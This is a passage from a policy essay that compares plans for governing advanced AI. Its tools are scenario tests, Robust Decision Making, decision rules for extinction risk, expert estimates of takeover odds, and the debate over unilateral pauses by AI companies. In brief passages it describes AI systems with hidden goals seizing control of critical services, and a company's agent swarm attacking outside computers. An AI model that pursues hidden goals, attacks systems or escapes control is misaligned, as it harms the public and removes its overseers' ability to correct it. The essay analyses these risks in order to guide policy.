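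One proposed policy is for America to beat China to AGI. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do if it succeeded and had a year before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until the lead ran out. Someone who can't say what America would do with its lead hasn't explained why the race is worth winning.

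A law making AI companies pay for any harm they cause might have stopped some risky products earlier in the *AI 2027* scenario, but it would do little once OpenBrain must choose between continuing with a model that may be misaligned and losing its lead to China. After an AI takeover, no court would be left to enforce the law. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could reasonably test liability in a different scenario, where it would do better. How well a policy rates therefore depends heavily on which scenario its evaluators consider realistic.

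The method's best result so far is a change to its inventors' own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI became better than the best human programmers. When they wrote this out, they realized that each country would need ways of checking on the other that did not exist yet. They added a crash program to develop these methods, and they now consider such a program more urgent in real life.

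One reader objected that governments do not always follow their incentives, and that an insult on television could change American policy more than any strategic interest. The essay allows for leaders who act against their interests, provided that the scenario explains why. A larger limitation is that passing the test proves little, because a writer with enough freedom to choose the circumstances can make almost any policy succeed in one scenario. The essay suggests asking how far the scenario had to depart from the most likely future before the policy made a difference.

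Outsiders can also find problems that a plan's writers missed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of suggestions for further work, includes Tom Davidson's objection that the plan leaves "dry tinder". The world would keep building chips while rules prevented companies from using them to speed up AI research. If the rules broke down, companies could redirect all those chips at once. One solution would be to limit the number of chips instead, which would also be easier for inspectors to enforce. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make the fastest period of AI progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8.

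### Has inaction had the same test?

Larsen writes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival to Plan A in nearly as much depth. The rivals he has in mind include the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and Amodei's June 2026 essay. He would like to see scenarios for an indefinite halt, strict domestic rules before any treaty, a cap on each country's chips, and a single international laboratory. He would also welcome scenarios for plans he thinks are worse than his own but easier to adopt.

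Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no detailed story for the present course either. He sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, most of them do not want to hand control of the world to AI systems but have no better idea of how to manage superintelligence.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures in which Britain adds no policy on AI, so that departments can test their ideas against them. This is the closest anyone has come to describing inaction in detail, though the report assumes inaction only by Britain. For an earlier edition in 2023, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 futures and removed the implausible ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties: how capable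 AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how well countries cooperate.

The results of inaction differ widely across the five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, cyber defenses mostly keep up with attackers, and the economic gains are small. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all intellectual work from 2029, and systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical services. British policy is the same in both scenarios, so the difference has other causes.

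"Augmented Growth" is the most attractive of the five scenarios, with an economic boom and mostly secure AI, but in it Britain's allies have agreed on safety standards. A country can do well without a policy of its own if others have good ones. The United States is less likely to benefit in this way, because the leading companies are American and few other governments could restrain them.

"Slow Burn" and the happier ending of "Plateau" are plausible stories in which adding no policy works out tolerably well, so inaction passes the minimum test. Both depend on AI progress slowing down. It is harder to write a plausible story in which AI keeps advancing quickly, as it did in 2026, and inaction still works out tolerably well.

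Such a story might begin with several American companies within a few months of each other in AI development, each using AI for much of its research. A swarm of one company's agents then attacks outside computers, as OpenAI's did, but this time the damage is serious. The company reports the incident, as state law requires, and the victims sue. The company would like to stop for six months to fix the problem, but its rivals would overtake it. The story ends well only if the fault is quick to fix, the rivals agree to wait too, or customers and insurers punish unsafe companies severely enough to make caution profitable. None of these is absurd. Rival company heads quickly endorsed pacing in September, and Waymo prospered with the best safety record. But each step needs evidence, and no defender of inaction appears to have published a story that supplies it.

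### Robust Decision Making

A story can vary only a few assumptions before it becomes unreadable. Robust Decision Making, the procedure that RAND researchers developed to find robust options, uses a computer to vary many at once. It goes as follows:

1. List the policies under consideration, the uncertain facts that could affect them, the models that connect policies to results, and the measures of success.
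2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain facts.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. Change the policy to protect it against those conditions, and run it again.

The third step distinguishes the method from ordinary forecasting. Analysts start with a policy and look for conditions that would make it fail, which people can do together even if they disagree about how likely each future is. In ordinary forecasting, analysts usually agree on those likelihoods first and then choose a policy.

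*Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010), by Robert Lempert and David Groves, applied the method to a water agency east of Los Angeles. Lempert and Groves simulated the agency's long-term plan, which relied partly on recycled water and groundwater, under many combinations of climate, demand and cost. The plan became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local aquifer, all at the same time.

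The analysts then changed the plan. Letting the agency check its supplies regularly and invest more when it foresaw a shortage eliminated 72 percent of the high-cost results. Also starting the recycling program and an underground storage program sooner raised that to more than 80 percent. The agency could see that the revised plans were safer without first settling how much the climate would change.

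No one seems to have published a complete analysis of this kind for AGI policy. Gan's model does part of it by finding the point at which a regulator's promises fail, but it focuses on a few uncertainties. A small example with invented numbers shows what the method could add.

Suppose a government is choosing between no new policy and one year of pacing, and its measure of success is the chance of a catastrophe. Let x be that chance if a company launches AGI now. A year of safety research would remove a share s of the risk. There is also a chance r that a careless rival launches first during the year, with twice the risk. Then

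risk under pacing = (1 − r) × (1 − s) × x + r × 2x.

If x can be 5, 20 or 40 percent, s can be 5, 20 or 50 percent, and r can be 0, 10 or 30 percent, there are 27 combinations. The table shows the risk under pacing as a percentage of the risk under no new policy. It has only nine entries because x multiplies every term and so cancels out of the ratio.

| Chance that a careless rival launches first | Research removes 5% of the risk | 20% | 50% |
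|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| 10% | 106 | 92 | 65 |
| 30% | 127 | 116 | 95 |

Pacing lowers the risk in six of the nine cases, or 18 of the 27 combinations. It fails when r is greater than s ÷ (1 + s), which happens when research achieves little and a rival is likely to get ahead. An analyst would then look for a change that protects against this. If an agreement with the rival's government cut r to a third, pacing would fail in only one of the nine cases.

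A second measure, deaths from other causes during the delay, could change the result. These deaths amount to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If x is 5 percent and research removes only a twentieth of it, pacing lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Pacing then loses more lives than it saves, even with no rival.

The main obstacle to a real analysis is the lack of a model that people trust. The water agency could check its simulation against decades of rainfall records, but nobody has records of AGI launches. Running a bad formula thousands of times would only give a false impression of precision. Analysts could still include several rival models, perhaps one based on the AI Futures Project's expectations and another on those of Narayanan and Kapoor. If a policy did acceptably in both, people who agree about almost nothing else would have reason to support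 it.

### How scenarios mislead

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The typical estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

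This is impossible, since every future with both events is also one with a suspension. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens),

which can never be more than P(A). The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, and people mistook this for a higher probability. In a long scenario the effect can be large. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the ones before it have happened, has only an 11 percent chance of happening as written.

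It would also be a mistake to dismiss a broad outcome because one detailed route to it is unlikely. *AI 2027* will almost certainly be wrong in many details, but a takeover could happen in many other ways. The chance of a takeover is the combined probability of every route to it, so it can't be estimated from a single scenario.

Writing several scenarios does not necessarily help. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider possible futures for Canada and Japan. When they broke broad possibilities into specific scenarios and considered each one, they raised their probabilities so much that they added up to well over 100 percent. Experts who drew on many ideas were usually better forecasters than those committed to one big idea, but they were more prone to this error because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

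In debates about AI, this kind of bias favors whichever side has the more vivid stories. An official who has read *AI 2027* but no equally vivid account of inaction going well may fear inaction too much, while one who has spent a week imagining how regulators could wreck the economy may become too afraid of rules. Checking that the probabilities add up to 100 percent removes the most obvious error but doesn't correct a lopsided choice of stories. The AI Futures Project itself warns that people overestimate the likelihood of events they have pictured in detail, and says that becoming too attached to one scenario may be the greatest danger of its method.

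Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to test plans, which doesn't require knowing the odds. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods can predict AI reliably, so strategists should see how each option performs in several plausible futures. The British Government Office for Science likewise gives no likelihoods for its five futures. Such a test might show that a treaty depends on inspection technology nobody has built, which is useful to know however likely the treaty is.

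The reply works for finding faults in a plan, but choosing between plans requires judging which danger is greater. Adopting no new policy does badly if AI is hard to make safe and progress is fast, while pacing does badly if a careless rival is close behind. Even deciding that a future is plausible enough to include requires a rough judgment of its probability. Scenarios can still make it easier to compare the dangers. In the pacing example, officials who think a year of research would remove a fifth of the risk need only decide whether a careless rival's chance of launching first is above or below about 17 percent. They can gather evidence on that from chip supplies, intelligence reports and the rival's past behavior, without agreeing on the probability that AI will kill everyone.

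## Ranking options when all of them look bad

An official who has tested every policy against many futures may find that each has a fair chance of ending in disaster. The AI Futures Project called its own recommendation, a verified slowdown, "the least bad plan we currently know of". Someone can agree and still find the plan frightening, because the best option can still be unacceptable.

### Acceptable, or only better than the rest

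*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four coauthors, argues that people accept options, not risks. Every option combines some risk with costs and benefits, and whether to take it depends on the alternatives. A climber caught in a storm may sensibly go down a route with a 1 in 10 chance of a fatal fall if staying on the ridge means freezing to death. Taking the same route on a sunny day, with a safe path nearby, would be foolish. The risk of falling is the same on both days, so no single figure for "acceptable risk" would lead to the right choice on both.

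Regulators use fixed limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that an industry should not normally expose members of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. This works for a factory, because closing one that exceeds the limit removes the danger. It works badly for AGI if every option exceeds the limit, because a government that rejects them all ends up doing nothing, which is one of the options it rejected.

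Judging options only against each other has a weakness too, since almost anything looks good beside a bad enough alternative. A company can defend a reckless project by pointing to a more reckless rival. The result also depends on who wrote the list. One reader of the launch post complained that *AI 2040* leaves out a simple government takeover of the AI companies, although American law has precedents for it. A limit is still useful as a warning. If every option breaks a reasonable limit, governments should look for more options while using the best one they have.

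### The estimates for *AI 2040*

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's comparison of the plans, which assumes that the United States attempts each one from early 2029. "Racing" means developing AI at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the scenario's six authors assigned to each plan.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
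|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's AI program | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Racing | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that the slowdown is much better than the other four. The comparison omits an indefinite halt. That is a serious gap for Mowshowitz, who thinks every plan he knows of for living with superintelligence is about as bad as letting AI take charge, and that the only better option he knows of is not building it.

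Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how dangerous their slowdown plan is. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 percent. Lifland's figures imply a 28 percent chance of a takeover. The interview also gives the authors' odds of something like the plan happening as 5 to 20 percent, slightly higher than the range in the table.

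Racing is the closest match for no new policy. But the leading company might instead choose to spend its lead on safety, a plan that also involves no regulation. At the midpoints of the paper's ranges, racing is two and a half times as likely as this plan. No new policy would then avoid a takeover about 29 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for domestic regulation.

A company that spends its lead takes only about five weeks longer than one that races, but Lifland gives it a 15-point better chance of avoiding a takeover. Domestic regulation adds nearly five more months but only another 5 points. Lifland presumably thinks that how a company uses its computers and researchers matters a great deal, apart from how much time it has. If so, a rule that made companies spend more on safety could help even if it barely slowed them down.

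Ryan Greenblatt, another of the six authors, had published a similar ranking in October 2025, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. His estimates of takeover risk depend on how much effort people are willing to make:

| Situation | Takeover risk |
|---|---|
| An international agreement buys about ten years | 7% |
| The US government buys one to three years | 13% |
| The leading company spends its lead on safety | 20% |
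| The leading company mostly ignores the danger, but a small group of staff works on it | 45% |
| Nobody in charge makes a serious effort | 75% |

Charbel Raphael multiplied each risk by the probability of its situation and added the results, for a total of about 38 percent. More than four fifths of that comes from the last two rows, partly because their combined probability in the table is higher than that of the other three.

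Lifland rates a verified slowdown as more dangerous than Greenblatt rates a company merely using up its lead. A government that rejected any plan with more than a 25 percent chance of takeover would have three options left by Greenblatt's figures and none by Lifland's. Yet they rank the options in much the same order. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the order is right, because they work together and share many assumptions.

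### What survives if only the order is right

Some errors would not change the ranking. If AI is harder to make safe than Lifland thinks, the figures for all the plans are too high, but the slowdown probably still ranks first. Other errors affect only one plan. If China is more likely to cheat than he thinks, the figure for the slowdown should be lower, but the figure for racing should stay the same. The slowdown's figure would have to fall by 22 points to equal the figure for sabotage.

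If the figures are badly wrong but the order is correct, someone who could pick any plan and cared only about avoiding a takeover would need only the order. The gaps between the plans' chances start to matter once a plan has downsides. If the true chances of avoiding a takeover were 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95 percent, the slowdown would still come first, but it would be only 4 points better than racing.

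*AI 2040*'s slowdown delays superintelligence by ten years, and at present death rates about 7.5 percent of the world's population would die in that time. Someone who counted only people now alive and thought superintelligence would save them could reasonably prefer to race. But by Lifland's own figures the slowdown is ahead by 47 points, which far outweighs those deaths. The 7.5 percent is also probably too high, because in the story an enormous economic boom in the 2030s would bring better medicine long before 2040.

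A ranking also doesn't show how to divide effort between a good plan that is unlikely to happen and a bad one that is much more likely. The midpoints of the authors' ranges are a 9 percent chance of a verified slowdown and a 37.5 percent chance of racing. If we multiply these by Lifland's figures, the slowdown contributes about 6.5 percentage points to the total chance of avoiding a takeover, and racing contributes about 9.4. Racing is the worst plan in the table, but it accounts for more of the good outcomes than the slowdown, the best plan, because it is about four times as likely.

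Those totals do not show where more work would do the most good. Shifting 1 point of probability from racing to a slowdown improves the overall chance by 0.47 points, while making the race itself 1 point safer improves it by about 0.38. The choice depends mainly on which is easier to do, and the table does not cover that.

### Ties between catastrophes

Some decision rules stop working when every option could end in extinction. Maximin compares worst cases, so it ties if the worst case is always the same. Calling extinction infinitely bad has a similar effect on expected value, because any chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else:

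0.01 × (−∞) + 0.99 × 100 = −∞

0.99 × (−∞) + 0.01 × 100 = −∞.

If extinction counts as infinitely bad, a plan with a 1 percent chance of it scores the same as a plan with a 99 percent chance. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a similar objection to Pascal's wager in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). If heaven is infinitely good, then tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God is worth as much as believing, since half of infinity is still infinity. People who say that nothing could justify any risk of extinction mean to be cautious, but taken literally, their view gives them no reason to prefer the safer plan.

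One repair, called leximin, breaks a tie between worst outcomes by comparing the next-worst ones. Suppose the worked table of four policies also included a state in which AI kills everyone whatever governments do. All four policies would then have a worst score of 0, and leximin would rank the halt first because of its next-worst score, which is 30.

Leximin still ignores probabilities, so it can favor reckless plans. Suppose one plan has a 1 percent chance of extinction and otherwise scores 50, while another has a 90 percent chance of extinction and otherwise scores 60. Their worst cases tie, so leximin compares the next-worst outcomes and ranks the second plan higher, even though that plan has only a 10 percent chance of scoring 60.

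It makes more sense to compare the probabilities of extinction first and use other values only to break ties. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom recommended a similar rule of thumb, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. As a strict rule, it would let the smallest reduction in risk outweigh everything else people care about.

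For example, suppose pacing has a 10 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 100. A worldwide surveillance state cuts the chance to 9.9 percent, but the future it leads to is worth only 40. The strict rule picks the surveillance state. If extinction instead has a finite value of −E, then

EV(pacing) = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × E

EV(surveillance state) = 0.901 × 40 − 0.099 × E.

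The surveillance state comes out ahead only if E exceeds about 54,000, which makes extinction about 540 times as bad as the good future is good. Some people who care about all future generations might accept a number that high, but most people probably would not.

A large but finite penalty therefore seems the best of these repairs. It ranks plans by extinction risk when the risks are far apart, and by freedom or prosperity when they are close. Unlike an infinite penalty, it also requires people to say how bad they think extinction is.

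### Harms with no common scale

Any finite penalty puts extinction on the same scale as other harms, such as dictatorship or permanent stagnation, and it is far from obvious that all of these can be compared on one scale. The sabotage plan in *AI 2040* is a good test. The president merges the major American labs' work into a single project under presidential control, and cyberattacks on China escalate to physical sabotage. Hamamoto reports that the authors have "complicated feelings" about this plan. They think it might buy more time than relying on a company's lead, but that it carries a high risk of war and could lead to sabotage without any slowdown.

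Lifland estimates that sabotage is 5 percentage points more likely than domestic regulation to avoid a takeover, and equally likely to lead to a great future. But sabotage also carries a greater danger of war and of one person controlling the world's most powerful AI. Thoughtful people can know all the facts and still be undecided about whether the 5 points are worth those risks.

Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that many such pairs can be compared after all, because they stand in a fourth relation, which she called being "on a par". Her best-known argument uses two great artists and a bad one:

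1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was the more creative artist. They were not exactly equal either, since a slightly better Mozart would still not clearly beat Michelangelo.
2. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Those two can therefore be compared.
3. Now imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, that runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. One small improvement cannot turn a pair that can be compared into a pair that can't.
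4. Mozart and Michelangelo can therefore be compared, although neither is better and they are not equal. They must be on a par.

The third step is open to doubt, since small changes can add up to a difference that no single change makes. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome offered a different explanation. He argued that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which artist is better, and we don't need a fourth relation to explain the case.

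Extinction, dictatorship and stagnation could form a similar series. A mild, temporary dictatorship is clearly better than extinction, but a brutal, permanent one may not be. Views about stagnation differ just as widely. The thought of never having superintelligence troubles wolajacy far more than it troubles Grace.

If two policies are on a par, a government may choose either, but it should be careful about switching. Suppose it regards a halt as on a par with pacing, whether or not the pacing includes incident reports. It starts with pacing and reports, switches to a halt, and a few years later switches to pacing without reports. Each switch is reasonable by itself, yet the government ends up with a policy it considers worse than its first. To avoid this, it has to remember which options it has given up.

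A missing scale does not always prevent a ranking. Lifland's two columns divide the future into a takeover, a great future, and everything in between, which includes dictatorship, stagnation and merely disappointing results. Count a takeover as 0 and a great future as 100, let m be the average value of the futures in between, and assume that a great future requires avoiding a takeover. Then

value(slowdown) = 0.42 × 100 + 0.30 × m

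value(sabotage) = 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × m

value(domestic regulation) = 0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × m

value(racing) = 0.10 × 100 + 0.15 × m.

The slowdown stays in first place unless m is below −170, which would mean that the futures in between are worse than a takeover, on average, by 1.7 times the distance between a takeover and a great future. People who strongly disagree about how bad dictatorship and stagnation are can therefore still agree on the slowdown, if they accept the probabilities.

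Sabotage and domestic regulation are harder to rank. Sabotage is better if m is positive and worse if m is negative. The average could also differ between the two plans, since a project under one president's control probably makes dictatorship more likely. That difference could easily erase the 5-point advantage.

### Plans that may fail

Governments can try to negotiate a verified slowdown, but the talks may fail. The value of trying depends on how good the slowdown would be, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and what happens if it fails.

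With equal probabilities for the three states in the worked table, the slowdown averages 50, pacing 46.7 and no new policy 36.7. Let s be the probability that an attempt at a slowdown succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the country with no new policy, the attempt is worth

s × 50 + (1 − s) × 36.7,

which is more than pacing's 46.7 only if s is above 75 percent. If a failed attempt leaves the country with pacing, the attempt is worth s × 50 + (1 − s) × 46.7, which beats pacing at any chance of success at all. In general, a more ambitious plan beats a safer alternative when

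s > (alternative − fallback) ÷ (ambitious plan − fallback).

Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover give a similar answer. If failed talks lead to racing, attempting a slowdown beats domestic regulation only if s is above about 43 percent. The authors' odds of 3 to 15 percent are much lower, but they include the possibility that no president ever tries, so s, the chance of success once one does, could be a good deal higher.

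The formula supports putting domestic rules in place before the talks begin, so that the rules remain if the talks fail. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now favors having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so the domestic rules would also slow China somewhat during the negotiations.

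Lifland would instead begin with a pause, partly to show China that America is serious, and would turn to the sabotage plan only if the talks failed. He puts sabotage at 50 percent, above domestic regulation's 45, so on these numbers trying talks first would beat domestic regulation even if they failed. But the pause would use up part of the American lead. If that lowered the fallback to 40 percent, the talks would need about a 16 percent chance of success for the plan to match domestic regulation.

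A slowdown agreement can also collapse years after both sides sign it. Kokotajlo warns that companies could then resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If that lowered the chance of avoiding a takeover to 15 percent, the required chance of lasting success would rise to about 53 percent. But several years of safety research before the collapse might leave the world better off than an immediate race would.

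*AI 2040* tries to protect the fallback by putting each country's new data centers within easy reach of its rival. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the new computing power is lost without an attack on either country's homeland, and both sides return to roughly where they stood before. The plan requires each government to accept in advance that it may lose an enormous investment, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.

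### Choosing the lesser evil or refusing the menu

If the best plan probably won't happen, people who fear AI have to decide how far to help with a worse one. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes those who refuse to help. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which Alexander defines as the view that careful companies must stop building AI even if their rivals continue, that employees who care about safety should quit even if they work on safety, and that a careful country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if others race.

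Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he would also prepare a backup in case nobody can get one. The companies that care most about alignment would agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasts. They would pause at the last possible moment, because AI on the brink of superintelligence could help them most with safety research. A careful company that stopped today would have no lead left to use by then. Alexander thinks SURA gives up this backup for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

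The *AI 2040* estimates support part of Alexander's case. At the midpoint of each range, more than 80 percent of the total chance of avoiding a takeover comes from futures without a verified slowdown. The estimates leave about 10 percent unassigned, some of which belongs to an indefinite halt. Even if all of it went to halts as safe as the slowdown, about two thirds of the chance of avoiding a takeover would still come from futures without a global deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that this is Alexander's strongest point but replies that the two efforts mostly help each other. He also expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to do some good even if the race goes on.

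Irving (2026), who wants a pause now, replied to Alexander's post three days later in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, arguing that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In a better version, one leading company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves the affected staff to alignment and product work, and invites other companies to join. If its rivals do not pause, it resumes training.

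The formula for plans that may fail shows how much that last condition matters. Lifland gives a company that uses its lead late a 40 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose a pause by one company could set off a verified slowdown, which would raise that chance to 72 percent. If the slowdown doesn't follow, and the company stops for good while its rivals race on, the chance falls to 25 percent, so the pause is worth trying only if it has at least a 32 percent chance of setting off the slowdown. If the company instead resumes after a few weeks, and a failed pause lowers the chance of avoiding a takeover by only 3 points, a 9 percent chance of setting off the slowdown is enough.

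Those figures make the pause look better than it is, because one company's example might at best produce domestic regulation. If success yields 45 percent, the required chances rise to 75 percent for a permanent stop and about 38 percent for a temporary one. Alexander and Irving therefore disagree partly about how others would respond if a company stopped, which is hard to know until one does. A conditional pause would at least provide some evidence without sacrificing much.

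Alexander prefers companies to agree in advance that each will pause if the others do. Irving doubts that such an agreement is easier to get than a pause. To keep the promise, a company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. In Irving's own version, the paused company must make a similar judgment about whether enough others have joined. But when the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused may stay paused a little longer, while companies relying on a mutual promise all keep racing.

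The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) took Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that safety takes resources that only companies with a lead can spare, so if the leaders paused, less careful companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is a good objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one if the lead is already tiny. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic's lead may be less than a month when the time comes to use it. Using up so short a lead would be hardly better than racing, and a failed pause would give up very little.

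Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), arguing that Alexander's backup plan amounts to racing, because careful companies go as fast as they can so that the good side reaches dangerous AI first. Any company can justify racing in the same way. The two plans do differ at the end, when the careful company is supposed to stop, and Lifland values that difference at 15 points. But nobody outside the company can tell until then whether it will stop, and stopping would mean giving up enormous commercial gains. Alexander acknowledges some risk that it won't stop.

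In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes the analogies Alexander used to answer Buterin. Alexander votes for Democrats because he considers them the lesser of two evils. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, and he wants nuclear disarmament but not unilateral disarmament. Pace replies with a story about Mexico, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government and a citizens' militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

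The analogies differ in who is choosing. Alexander's voter and Ukrainian soldier have to pick a side or leave the other side unopposed, while Pace's government can stop both sides. A government that can regulate all its AI companies is in the same position as Pace's at home, so it doesn't need to back the least dangerous company. Abroad, it is closer to the position of the voter and soldier because it cannot order China to stop.

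They also differ in what the winner gets. If Ukraine wins, Ukrainians are free, but if a careful company wins the AI race and its AI escapes control, everyone loses, including the company. Alexander's examples are therefore a better fit for the fear that the wrong people will control AI than for the fear that nobody will.

The choice is hardest for employees of AI companies. Bernard Williams described a similar one in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because his actions should express his own convictions rather than merely respond to other people's plans. An engineer who quits an AI company on principle can make the same argument. It is weaker for a safety researcher, whose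 work may be something that a person with George's convictions would support.

The AI Futures Project accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but it refuses to campaign for one that might kill everyone. It would rather argue for something good and hope that enough others do the same. This is reasonable for a campaigner, who can't choose a policy but may be able to change which ones are available. A president has less freedom, because if a president refuses every imperfect plan while waiting for a treaty, the companies keep racing, and racing is the worst plan in the table by Lifland's estimates.
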